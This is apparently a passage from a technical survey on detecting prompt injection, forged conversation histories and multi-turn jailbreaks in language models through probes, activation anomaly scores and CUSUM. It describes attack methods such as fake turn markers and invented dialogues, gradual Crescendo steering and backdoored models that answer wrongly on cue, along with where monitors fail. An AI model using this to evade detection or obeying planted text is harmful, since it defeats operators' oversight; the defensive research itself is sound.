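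A model's probabilities can also shift after a change that the model doesn't mention, much as G. and Lindsey found lower entropy on a model's own text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) examined both the probabilities and the models' comments in the same replies. While 19 open models answered factual questions, the test software replaced every "the" they wrote with an odd word such as "scarf". For all 19 models, average surprisal over the next eight tokens was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in untampered answers. Yet the models said that a word had been switched in fewer than 0.1% of the replies. Models that remarked on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the question.

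Cetoli didn't ask the models about tampering, and a direct question might have led them to report it more often. The surprisal figures are averages over thousands of trials, so they don't measure how often a detector would catch the change in a single transcript.

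## Reading from activations who seems to be speaking

Asking a model who wrote a turn reveals only its answer. Operators who run an open-weight model can also use a probe on its activations to estimate which speaker each token resembles. Researchers have mostly tested such probes on prompt injection, but one experiment comes close to a forged history because it puts a whole conversation inside a single user message.

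### Role probes

In real conversations, the style of a text tends to vary with its label. Text under the user label tends to ask for things, and text under the reasoning label tends to weigh options, so a probe trained on conversations could learn the style and ignore the label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) prevents this by placing the same passages of ordinary web text under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. Because the words are identical under every label, the probe can learn only how the label changes the activations. The probe is a logistic regression on a middle layer that gives each token a probability for every role. A token with an 85% probability for reasoning has activations much like those of web text under the reasoning label.

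Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short chat about growing tomatoes, produced by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They scored the chat with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole chat inside a single user label. The table gives average scores.

| Text and score | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
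| Assistant replies, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User messages, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Style almost entirely determined the scores, although the probe had learned from labels alone. Assistant replies falsely labelled as user text had a user score of only 1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way as text labelled as reasoning. In a larger test with 200 conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, assistant replies that they relabelled as tool output kept an average assistant score of 85% to 98%.

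This seems to conflict with Li, Li and colleagues' finding that open models rely on the label when asked who wrote a text. But the two studies used mostly different models, and one measured answers to a question while the other measured a score at each token. A model could represent a passage as assistant-like and still rely on the label when it answers.

Attackers can exploit this confusion by making planted text sound as if it came from a more trusted speaker. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Every attempt used the same planted command and varied only the text around it, so the command's content can't explain the difference.

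### When the label and the style disagree

Ye and colleagues ask whether a mismatch between the label and the probe's estimate could flag an attack before the model replies, but they leave the question open. The tomato chat suggests this could work for a fake dialogue inside a user message. When the whole chat was under the user label, the real user text had a user score of 82% and the assistant's replies had a user score of 1%. A detector could look for long stretches with a high assistant score inside a user message, and a CUSUM over those scores could estimate where each invented reply begins.

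Attackers use this kind of forgery. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The top teams often put fake turn markers in their emails so that the model would read part of the text as a new user message. Some attacks also included invented conversations about the email.

Honest users would also trigger this detector when they paste in a chatbot's answer to ask for a shorter version, or an old transcript to continue it. The detector would correctly identify the passage as sounding like an assistant, even though nobody has tried to deceive the model. Ye and colleagues don't report how often genuine user messages contain such passages.

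An inserted assistant turn is much harder to detect this way. If the forger imitates the model's usual replies, the text sounds like an assistant and carries the assistant label, so there is no mismatch. The same applies to a prefill. A clumsy forgery might still stand out. For example, the blunt instructions that Kaya and colleagues placed under the assistant label sound more like a user. The test with 200 conversations also doesn't show how a reply by a person or another company's model would score, because each model had written the assistant replies itself.

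Forged system messages pose a different problem because the system score in gpt-oss-20b depends mainly on position. Unlabelled text at the very start of the input scored close to 100%, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began at token 100 averaged about 5%. A genuine system message in the middle of a conversation would therefore look as suspicious as a forged one.

### Five signals on the same attacks

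*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared a version of the role probe with four other internal signals in two open-weight models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 prompts with planted instructions and 1,000 benign prompts in the same format, a trusted task followed by outside content. The prompts had no earlier turns, so the study tested prompt injection rather than forged histories.

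The five signals were:

- *Attention diversion*, from a method called Attention Tracker, measures how far the model's attention moves from the task to the outside content.
- The *exposure probe* reads activations just before the reply. Gupta and Tembey trained it on agent transcripts to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- The *role score* measures how much the outside content resembles system text.
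- *J-lens* translates activations into words the model might go on to say, and a classifier then looks for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". It also uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't be computed in full before the model answers.
- *PIShield* is a classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, using activations at the last token of the prompt.

Attention diversion needs a little more explanation. An attention head is a component of the model that draws information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight. Let A(task) be the total weight that a head gives to the task and A(content) the total it gives to the outside content. Then:

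focus = A(task) / (A(task) + A(content))

The attack score is 1 minus the average focus over selected heads. If the weights are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the content, the focus is 0.75 and the score is 0.25. If an attack reverses the weights, the score rises to 0.75. Gupta and Tembey chose heads whose focus dropped clearly under simple synthetic attacks. This left 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

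They also checked whether each model had followed the planted instruction. Qwen followed it in 800 of the 2,000 attacks and Gemma in 569. This table gives the AUROC against the benign prompts separately for successful and failed attacks.

| Signal | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention diversion | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
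| Role score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the first three signals were better at detecting successful attacks, and J-lens and PIShield were better at detecting failed ones. Over all attacks, the exposure probe did best on Qwen (0.836) and PIShield did best on Gemma (0.935), but both rankings depend on how many of the attacks succeeded.

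### Present, recognised or obeyed

Gupta and Tembey explain the split by what each signal measures. An injection can be present without the model recognising it, and the model can recognise it and still follow it. PIShield was trained on examples of injections being present, while J-lens is used to look for signs that the model has recognised one. Both give a strong signal for crude attacks, which the model can also refuse easily. Attention diversion measures how much the model draws on the outside content as it starts to reply, so it is highest when the attack is working.

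Other research supports the distinction. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues, who found that in 47% of 634 turns where an exposure probe correctly flagged an injection, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but didn't act to avoid it. Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, a system whose probe detected the presence of an injection with an AUROC of 1.000. The same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained on success reached 0.953.

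For a forged history, the operator usually wants to know whether someone else wrote the turn, whatever the model does next. This concerns presence, which is separate from resistance, as in Wang and colleagues' tests. Attention diversion would also be hard to apply, because it needs the input to have a trusted part and an untrusted part. In a transcript, all the earlier assistant turns are supposed to be trustworthy, and a genuine one should influence the reply.

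The attack set also makes the results harder to interpret. To increase the number of successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with versions that had an extra directive appended. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%) but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen (7%). On Gemma, some of the difference between successful and failed attacks may therefore come from the shared wording of the added directives. This explanation is less likely for Qwen, where the gap for attention diversion was just as large.

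Attention diversion did much worse on agent tasks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read realistic data such as bank records and chat messages. It performed close to chance for most of the five model families. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 51 AgentDojo samples and small models, mostly from 2024.

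Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure to long, structured tool outputs. One reason may be that the formula adds up attention over all the tokens in the content. If each task token gets ten times as much attention as each content token, a 20-token task with a 100-token document has an attack score of 0.33, but the same task with a harmless 1,000-token document has a score of 0.83. Long conversations could cause the same problem. Kawasaki and Lee also replaced the simple average with a classifier that weights each head separately. This improved results on agent benchmarks, but a classifier trained on other data still did poorly on AgentDojo.

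### TaskTracker

TaskTracker, an earlier method from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside text. It records the activations at the last token twice, first when the model has only the user's task and then when it has both the task and the outside text. A linear probe uses the difference to estimate whether the text added a new instruction.

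On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.99, even on harmful instructions, although the training examples were harmless ones such as trivia questions. On a harder private dataset with longer documents and several languages, one probe's AUROC fell to 0.934, then rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that they don't know what the activations capture. A related version measures the distance between the two states. The distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction, so this version too detects the instruction's presence rather than whether the model followed it.

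They also measured this distance at each word. In text with a planted instruction, the distance began to rise where the instruction started and kept growing as the model processed more text. A change-point detector could use this signal to locate the instruction, but they left that for future work.

In another experiment, they used 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations as the outside text and asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise them. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with planted instructions. The distance fell to the clean level only when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation. Genuine conversations are full of requests, so a detector of new instructions will tend to flag them. It would probably also miss a forged assistant turn that promises a refund, because that turn contains no instruction.

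### What else a probe can learn

Probes can also score well by recognising which dataset a test example came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The probes used activations from a single reading instead of a difference in activations, so they are similar to TaskTracker but not the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset with a probe trained only on the others. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

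Several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. A probe trained on part of a collection of real business emails wrongly flagged under 1% of the remaining emails, while a probe that had never seen the collection flagged 17%. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including removing the directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, but none eliminated this difference.

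Length and position can also reveal which prompts were attacked. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied injections against an agent that reads web pages, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.705 when the injection was hidden in the page's text and 0.771 when it was hidden in a tool result. A simple classifier with no access to activations scored 1.000 from four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and how much longer it was than the clean version. The last number guarantees that score, because only the attacked prompts had anything added. A real detector wouldn't have a clean version to compare with, but the experiment shows how easily a detector can score well on a test by measuring length.

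When the injection was a visible banner on the page, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. Li and colleagues then replaced the banner's message with gibberish in the same font, colour and position. The probe scored the gibberish about as high as the real attacks, with an AUROC of 0.489 between the two. It separated the attacks almost perfectly from a blank coloured rectangle, but less well from harmless instructions, with an AUROC of 0.718. These figures come from 20 test sessions on one model, so they don't rule out that the probe also learned something about meaning.

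Role probes avoid some of these problems because their training text is the same under every label, but experiments on forged histories could easily reintroduce them. If researchers insert a forged turn into only half of their transcripts, those transcripts will be longer and have an extra message. A fairer test would replace a genuine reply with a forged one of similar length in the same place. It would also include worked examples written by developers among the benign cases, since otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting text the model did not write.

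## Scoring how unusual the activations are

Most of the probes described so far were trained on examples of attacks, but defenders have few examples of forged histories. An operator can instead fit a density-based anomaly score using only activations from genuine, trusted conversations, for instance those at the last token of each assistant turn.

Researchers have tested such scores on harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), models trained to answer wrongly on cue, and hallucinations. None of the studies below used forged histories.

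### Ways to measure distance from normal

The Mahalanobis distance describes the trusted data by their average and their spread. Its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new activation vector and μ is the average of the trusted vectors. Σ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each dimension and how much each pair of dimensions varies together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number. If the dimensions are independent, the formula divides each difference by that dimension's standard deviation, squares it and adds up the results.

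Correlations between dimensions affect the Mahalanobis distance a lot. Suppose two dimensions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second.

A single average fits badly when the trusted data contain both code and small talk. A *Gaussian mixture* instead fits several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own average, covariance and share of the data. An activation's score is the negative logarithm of their combined density at that activation.

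*Nearest-neighbour scores* assume no particular shape for the distribution of trusted examples. The simplest is the distance from the new point to, for example, the tenth-closest trusted example. A refinement, the *local outlier factor*, compares the density around the new point with the density around its neighbours, so a point just outside a tight cluster can stand out.

An *isolation forest* splits the data at random values of randomly chosen dimensions until each point is alone. Unusual points take fewer splits on average, so the number of splits gives the score.

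Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, combine nearest-neighbour ranks with an isolation forest. They start with 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly malicious ones. At every layer of the model, they rank all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and average the ranks of the ten closest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if those ten are the closest of all, and 45.5 if 40 malicious prompts are closer than any of them. An isolation forest fitted to harmless prompts then scores how unusual the sequence of averages across the layers is.

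The anomalies were jailbreaks, which the detector had not seen before. The average AUROC across four models and ten attack methods was 0.94. On Llama-2-7B, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. But a quarter of the harmless reference prompts also had alarming words and came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. The low rate may mean only that the detector is less likely to flag prompts similar to its reference data.

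### Thousands of dimensions

Llama-2-13B computes 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. Suppose these are independent and normally distributed, and the operator has rescaled each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of their squares. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so for an ordinary point the sum averages 5,120, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 5,120), or about 101.

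Suppose a forged turn shifts one dimension by five standard deviations. The shift would be obvious in that dimension alone, but it adds 25 to the sum on average. That is a quarter of the sum's standard deviation, so the AUROC is only about 0.57.

If the operator had measured only ten dimensions, including the one that shifted, a normal sum would average 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The same increase of 25 would then be more than five standard deviations, and the AUROC would be about 0.99.

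The correlations in real activations don't make the Mahalanobis distance less noisy, because the formula rescales every direction to the same variance. The squared distance of a normal point still averages 5,120, and directions in which genuine text hardly varies add as much noise as the important ones. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. It has about 13 million separate entries, and the estimate has no inverse unless the operator has more than 5,120 trusted examples.

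Shifts that affect many dimensions are much easier to detect. A shift of half a standard deviation in all 5,120 dimensions adds 1,280 to the sum, which is more than twelve times the sum's own standard deviation. Harmful content may well change activations this broadly, since the plain Mahalanobis distance detects much of it. Nobody seems to have measured how broadly a harmless forged reply changes them.

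In high dimensions, very few points also lie near the average. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used a separate text encoder to turn 10,000 harmless texts into vectors of 1,024 numbers, and plotted each vector's distance from the average. The distances closely followed the theoretical curve for independent dimensions, with most of the texts in a thin shell around the average. A forged turn made of stock phrases might lie closer to the average than genuine turns, and an alarm that reacts only to large distances would miss it.

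A *sparse autoencoder* can give fewer and better dimensions. It is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) use dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which a typical text activates around 100. They then group the trusted texts into clusters with similar features. For LLaMA3-8B, 72 directions are needed to account for 90% of the variance over all the trusted texts, but only 22 are needed among the most active features of a typical cluster.

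Their simpler detector keeps only the features that trusted text activates most often and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. Ignoring the other features raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma 4 26B, but made almost no difference on four other models. When used to detect forgeries, this detector could miss a forged turn that differs from genuine ones only in features that genuine turns rarely activate, because it discards those features.

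### Harmful text and unfamiliar text

Chen and colleagues compared several scores on the same data, using about 206,000 safe examples as the normal set and requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks as the anomalies. Each model replied to every input, and the detectors used the activations at the last token of the reply. The table averages the results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The one-class SVM in the first row draws a boundary around most of the trusted data.

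| Method | AUROC | Harmful cases caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.86 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 61% |
| Most frequent sparse features | 0.90 | 47% |
| Sparse features learned for each cluster | 0.91 | 62% |
| Probe trained on harmful examples | 0.99 | 94% |

Training without attack examples lowers AUROC by about 0.1. The loss is much larger at a fixed false-positive rate, where the best density score missed 38% of the harmful cases, compared with 6% for the trained probe.

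The false-positive rate in the table applies only to text that resembles the trusted set. Chen and colleagues also tried two kinds of harmless text that the trusted set lacked: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. At the same threshold, the frequent-feature detector flagged between 12% and 92% of this text, depending on the model. On five of the six models, it flagged a larger share of this harmless text than of the harmful text. It caught at most 30% of the harmful text in this test, less than the table suggests, perhaps because the researchers pooled the three kinds of harmful text instead of averaging their detection rates.

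They largely fixed this with labelled examples. Unfamiliar harmless texts and harmful texts mostly fell into different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the score separately within each cluster, using 1% of each kind of text. False alarms on the unfamiliar text fell to 4% or less. But the fix required about 540 labelled harmless examples and more than 600 harmful ones, which gives up the method's main attraction. The test texts also came from the same two harmless sources as the labelled ones, so a third unfamiliar source could raise the false alarm rate again.

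*Trust the Typical* has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Its normal set is about 40,000 safe prompts, and its anomalies are toxic posts and jailbreaks. It uses three text encoders instead of the chat model's activations. For each encoder, it computes four numbers that describe where a text lies relative to the safe prompts, such as whether the text falls among them and how many are close to it. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM then scores the resulting twelve numbers.

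Results ranged from excellent to poor. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one benchmark, the SVM version flagged 2% of safe prompts. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, it flagged 88% of safe prompts, and its AUROC was 0.61. The neighbourhood features helped on most benchmarks. Without them, a Gaussian mixture fitted to one encoder's vectors had an AUROC of 0.27 on a set of blunt harmful requests, so it usually scored those requests as more typical than the safe prompts.

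Ganguly and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in 14 languages, after fitting the detector to English alone. But the safe texts in the comparison came from the same English corpus, so a detector that flagged all German text would have done just as well on the German test.

### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

A forged history may contain nothing harmful, so a test without harmful content is more relevant. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging a text's sentiment. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names, including Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another set, including Bob.

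The normal data were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test data were hard questions. The detector had to accept hard questions with new Alice-like names and flag hard questions with Bob-like names, so it had to allow for harder questions and unfamiliar names while still detecting the change in how the model worked.

The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and the local outlier factor did slightly better. Results varied widely by task. On the arithmetic tasks, the average over all methods was between 0.86 and 0.97. On sentiment, it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, although both models had learned the faulty rule.

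Switching to another density score rarely helped. Results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Where the two groups' activations overlapped, every score based on them tended to fail. Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test prompts did modestly better, and an investigator with a large batch of suspect transcripts could take the same approach.

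Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were just responding to the name. A detector of forged turns could likewise respond to a harmless marker, such as a timestamp that the forging software leaves out.

### Scoring a stream of tokens

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use the Mahalanobis distance to stop a jailbroken model in the middle of its reply. They fit one normal distribution to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, so the method needs harmful examples as well as harmless ones. The score for a token is

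D²(harmless) − D²(malicious)

This is positive when the activations are closer to the malicious examples. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it is the log-likelihood ratio of the two distributions, which is what a CUSUM would add up. Liu and colleagues instead average it over the last eight tokens and over eight layers, leaving out extreme values, and blend the result with the previous score. An alarm requires three high scores in a row.

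The alarm came after an average of 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks and 86 for the one detected most slowly. On Vicuna-7B, using the score alone wrongly stopped 18.4% of harmless requests, many of them chosen to sound sensitive. Adding a second stage, in which the model itself is used to classify the text as safe or unsafe, cut this to about 1%. Like LLaMA Guard, that stage would not help detect forged histories that contain nothing unsafe.

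At the end of the prompt, the jailbreaks' activations often looked like those of harmless prompts. They moved towards the malicious region only as the model wrote its reply, and on Llama-2-7B this took more than 37 tokens. A detector that checks a history before the model replies would have only the activations from before this shift.

Itkin's study of hallucinations shows how much a poor density model can slow detection in a stream, although its measurements came from the text and token probabilities, not from activations. Among the onsets each detector caught, a CUSUM with normal distributions took 41 tokens to react, compared with 11 to 13 for the learned score. Even a logistic regression that scored each token separately took 31. Adding measurements made the normal model worse because each one introduced its own modelling error.

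Most of the improvement came from scoring single tokens better. A nonlinear classifier with no memory had a detection delay of 18 tokens, and feeding its scores into a CUSUM cut the delay by another 4.5. Itkin also replaced the recurrent network's single score with one that squares and adds deviations across the network's 64 internal dimensions, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. This raised the delay from 11.5 tokens to 18.1, while a linear score over the same dimensions had a delay of 12.7. The squared score was noisier, so it needed a higher threshold to keep false alarms at the same level.

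### Why unusual text may be genuine

A density score measures how rare a turn is among genuine ones. Evidence of forgery also depends on how common such turns are among forgeries. Suppose one genuine turn in 10,000 is in Finnish, but only one forged turn in 100,000. A Finnish turn would get a high anomaly score, even though being in Finnish lowers the odds that it is forged by a factor of ten. The same goes for a rare subject, such as transporting a cello.

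The opposite error, missing a forged turn, is more serious. If an airline's assistant has approved hundreds of real refunds, a forged approval in the same style may have ordinary activations. A distribution fitted to turns from all conversations gives little information about whether the model wrote that approval in this conversation.

An experiment by Ganguly and colleagues comes fairly close to this case. They used a dataset in which people had chosen between two replies to the same prompt, and treated the preferred replies as normal and the rejected ones as anomalous. Every detector they tried performed about as well as guessing. The two replies often differed by only a few words, and the encoders gave them nearly identical vectors. The researchers blame the data, since even the preferred replies contained a lot of offensive language. But a forged reply could be just as similar to the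 genuine one it replaces.

The chat model's activations may contain more useful information than a text encoder's. G. and Lindsey's steering experiments suggest that some directions in Llama 70B's activations track how surprising the last token was. An operator could fit the density to a few such directions, which would avoid most of the dimension problem. But the resulting score would probably overlap heavily with surprisal, which takes less compute and has a clearer false-alarm theory.

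The operator also has to decide what counts as normal. If the trusted set contains only the model's own replies, the detector may flag legitimate text from other sources, such as a website owner's greeting. Adding such text to the trusted set reduces these false alarms, but it also trains the detector to accept assistant turns that the model did not write.

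## Adding up weak signals across turns

A density score measures how unusual each assistant turn is separately. If a forger spreads an invented agreement over several turns, each one may be only slightly unusual, so a detector would do better to combine evidence across turns. Researchers have developed this idea for a different attack, in which a user gradually steers a model towards harmful content. In the best-known version, Crescendo, the user starts with innocent questions and builds each new request on the model's last answer, so no single message looks dangerous.

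In such a conversation, the user sent every message and the model wrote every reply, so the transcript would match a trusted copy exactly. A forged history would differ from its trusted copy, may contain nothing harmful, and reaches the detector all at once.

One attack on conversation histories resembles gradual steering in that it splits a false premise into harmless fragments. Giovanny and colleagues' exact checks missed this attack, and they recommend monitoring how the whole conversation develops instead of checking each fragment.

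### How far activations travel

*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) treats a conversation as a path through activation space. After each user message, the model processes the whole conversation so far, and the detector records a middle layer's activation vector at the last token. Five features describe the path up to that point. The table calculates them for a toy conversation of three user turns with two-dimensional activations of (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 10).

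| Feature at turn t | Definition | Value at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Distance from the previous turn's vector | 6 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between this vector and the previous one | 0.92 |
| Path length | Sum of all drifts so far | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Acceleration | This drift minus the previous drift | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Mean drift | Path length divided by t − 1 | 11 / 2 = 5.5 |

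Kulkarni hypothesizes that an attacker who builds trust, changes direction and then escalates moves the activations further than an ordinary user does. A classifier made of decision trees takes the activation vector and the five features at every user turn. It flags the conversation if it gives any turn a probability above 0.5 of being adversarial.

For the first tests, a large Qwen model wrote all the conversations, including 597 attacks and 200 benign chats held back for evaluation. On Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that used only the activation vector caught 76.2% of the attacks. With the five features added, it caught 93.8% and flagged 3.5% of the benign chats.

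The features don't work well without the activations. Across the four models Kulkarni tested, the five features alone caught 87% to 93% of attacks but flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations. A simple threshold on path length caught nearly every attack but flagged 29% to 62% of benign conversations.

The detector was more likely to raise an alarm before the first openly harmful request when the attacker spent more turns steering the conversation. It did so in 22% to 26% of attacks with about two steering turns, and in 66% to 83% of attacks with nearly seven. A history with a single forged turn has no steering phase in which the detector could raise an early alarm.

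### From synthetic chats to real ones

Kulkarni then took detectors trained on the synthetic conversations and ran them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models. The detectors flagged 99.1% of the benign chats.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a different signal. Its detector pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes how training would change the model's weights to make that reply more likely. It measures how closely this change matches the one that unsafe requests typically produce. The AUROC was 0.98 against synthetic benign chats but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of the real ones. Length may explain part of the gap, since most of the synthetic chats had only two turns.

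Kulkarni largely solved the problem by retraining the detector on a mix of 1,125 synthetic conversations, 1,200 real chats and 300 attacks from SafeDialBench, a benchmark with seven other attack strategies. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the retrained detector caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set and flagged 2.4% of benign conversations.

The average combines sources with very different detection rates. Only 166 of the 963 test attacks came from real chats, and the detector caught 55.3% of those, compared with 95.5% of the synthetic attacks and all of those from SafeDialBench. The published false-positive rates are also inconsistent. Kulkarni gives 2.0% for the synthetic benign chats and 5.4% for the real ones, which would make the overall rate about 4.6%, not the published 2.4%. This difference matters when attacks are rare.

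The real attacks also differed in kind from the synthetic ones. Kulkarni counted a message in a real chat as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged it. The first such message came about a quarter of the way through the conversation, compared with four fifths in the synthetic attacks, so many of these users probably didn't attempt gradual steering.

Each source was necessary. Without real chats in the training data, the detector flagged every benign real chat, and without SafeDialBench it caught none of that benchmark's attacks. A detector of forged histories would probably also need to train on genuine conversations from its own application and on forgeries similar to those it will face.

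Labelling individual turns mattered as much as the choice of conversations. Each turn in the synthetic data is labelled benign, pivoting (steering towards a harmful request without making it) or adversarial. When Kulkarni trained the classifier with one label per conversation instead, the false-positive rate on synthetic chats rose from 0.5–2% to 50–59%. This is probably because attacks begin with ordinary questions. If those questions carry the attack label, the classifier learns to flag similar questions in benign chats, and one flagged turn is enough to flag the conversation.

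The single label also had only two categories, so the experiment changed two things at once and doesn't show whether the pivoting label itself reduces false alarms. Researchers who build forged histories know which turns they replaced, so they could label each turn with little extra work. Labelling the whole transcript as forged would risk the same error.

### Path length and the number of turns

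Path length can only grow, so it partly measures how long the conversation is. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show how much this can distort a result. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks, turned each message into a vector with a text encoder, and tried to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the path. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991 whether or not it received the number of turns. Without that number, it relied on path length instead.

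Most of the original result came from counting turns. Attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, so some signal remained.

Their task differs from Kulkarni's, which was to separate attacks from benign chats, but the same confound could arise. Kulkarni removed the turn's position from the features after finding that detection improved slightly without it. The classifier can still recover the position, because path length divided by mean drift is always t − 1. In the toy example, 11 / 5.5 = 2, so this is the third turn.

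On real chats, long attacks were the hardest to detect. The four detectors caught 53% to 58% of attacks in conversations of up to ten turns, but only 31% to 42% in those with more than twenty. Kulkarni suggests that long benign conversations also drift a lot, which makes attacks stand out less.

### CUSUM on risk scores

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply the CUSUM recursion to turns instead of tokens. After each user message and before the reply, they take an activation vector from Qwen2.5-7B and compress it to 69 numbers, five of which measure its position along directions associated with refusal. A small network converts these numbers into a risk score r between 0 and 1. The detector takes the log-odds of the score, subtracts a baseline κ and adds the result to a running total G:

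Λ = ln [ r / (1 − r) ]

G = max(0, previous G + Λ − κ)

The baseline κ is the average of Λ over benign conversations. Suppose it corresponds to a risk score of 0.05, so κ is ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. A message with a risk score of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.39 and adds about 1.56 to the total. Three such messages add about 4.7, although the network rated each one as probably safe.

The detector raises an alarm when the total, G, reaches a threshold. If G is somewhat below the threshold, a second component simulates sixteen possible three-turn continuations of the conversation, eight using messages from past attacks and eight using messages from benign chats. If the attack continuations lead to a much higher G than the benign ones, this component raises the alarm early.

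Yan and colleagues tested the system on three sets of gradual attacks. The last column shows how many turns, on average, the alarm came before the model first complied.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 |

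Removing CUSUM raised the false-positive rate on XGuard-Train from 7.9% to 13.8%, but it also raised the share of attacks caught to 93.8% and lengthened the advance warning to 1.49 turns. Adding up signals across turns therefore reduced false alarms, but the detector missed more attacks and reacted later. A higher threshold on single turns might have had a similar effect, but Yan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

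The order of the turns matters too. Shuffling the turns within each conversation reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633 for the network that models how risk develops. A classifier that judged turns independently scored 0.517 in the same test, which is close to guessing.

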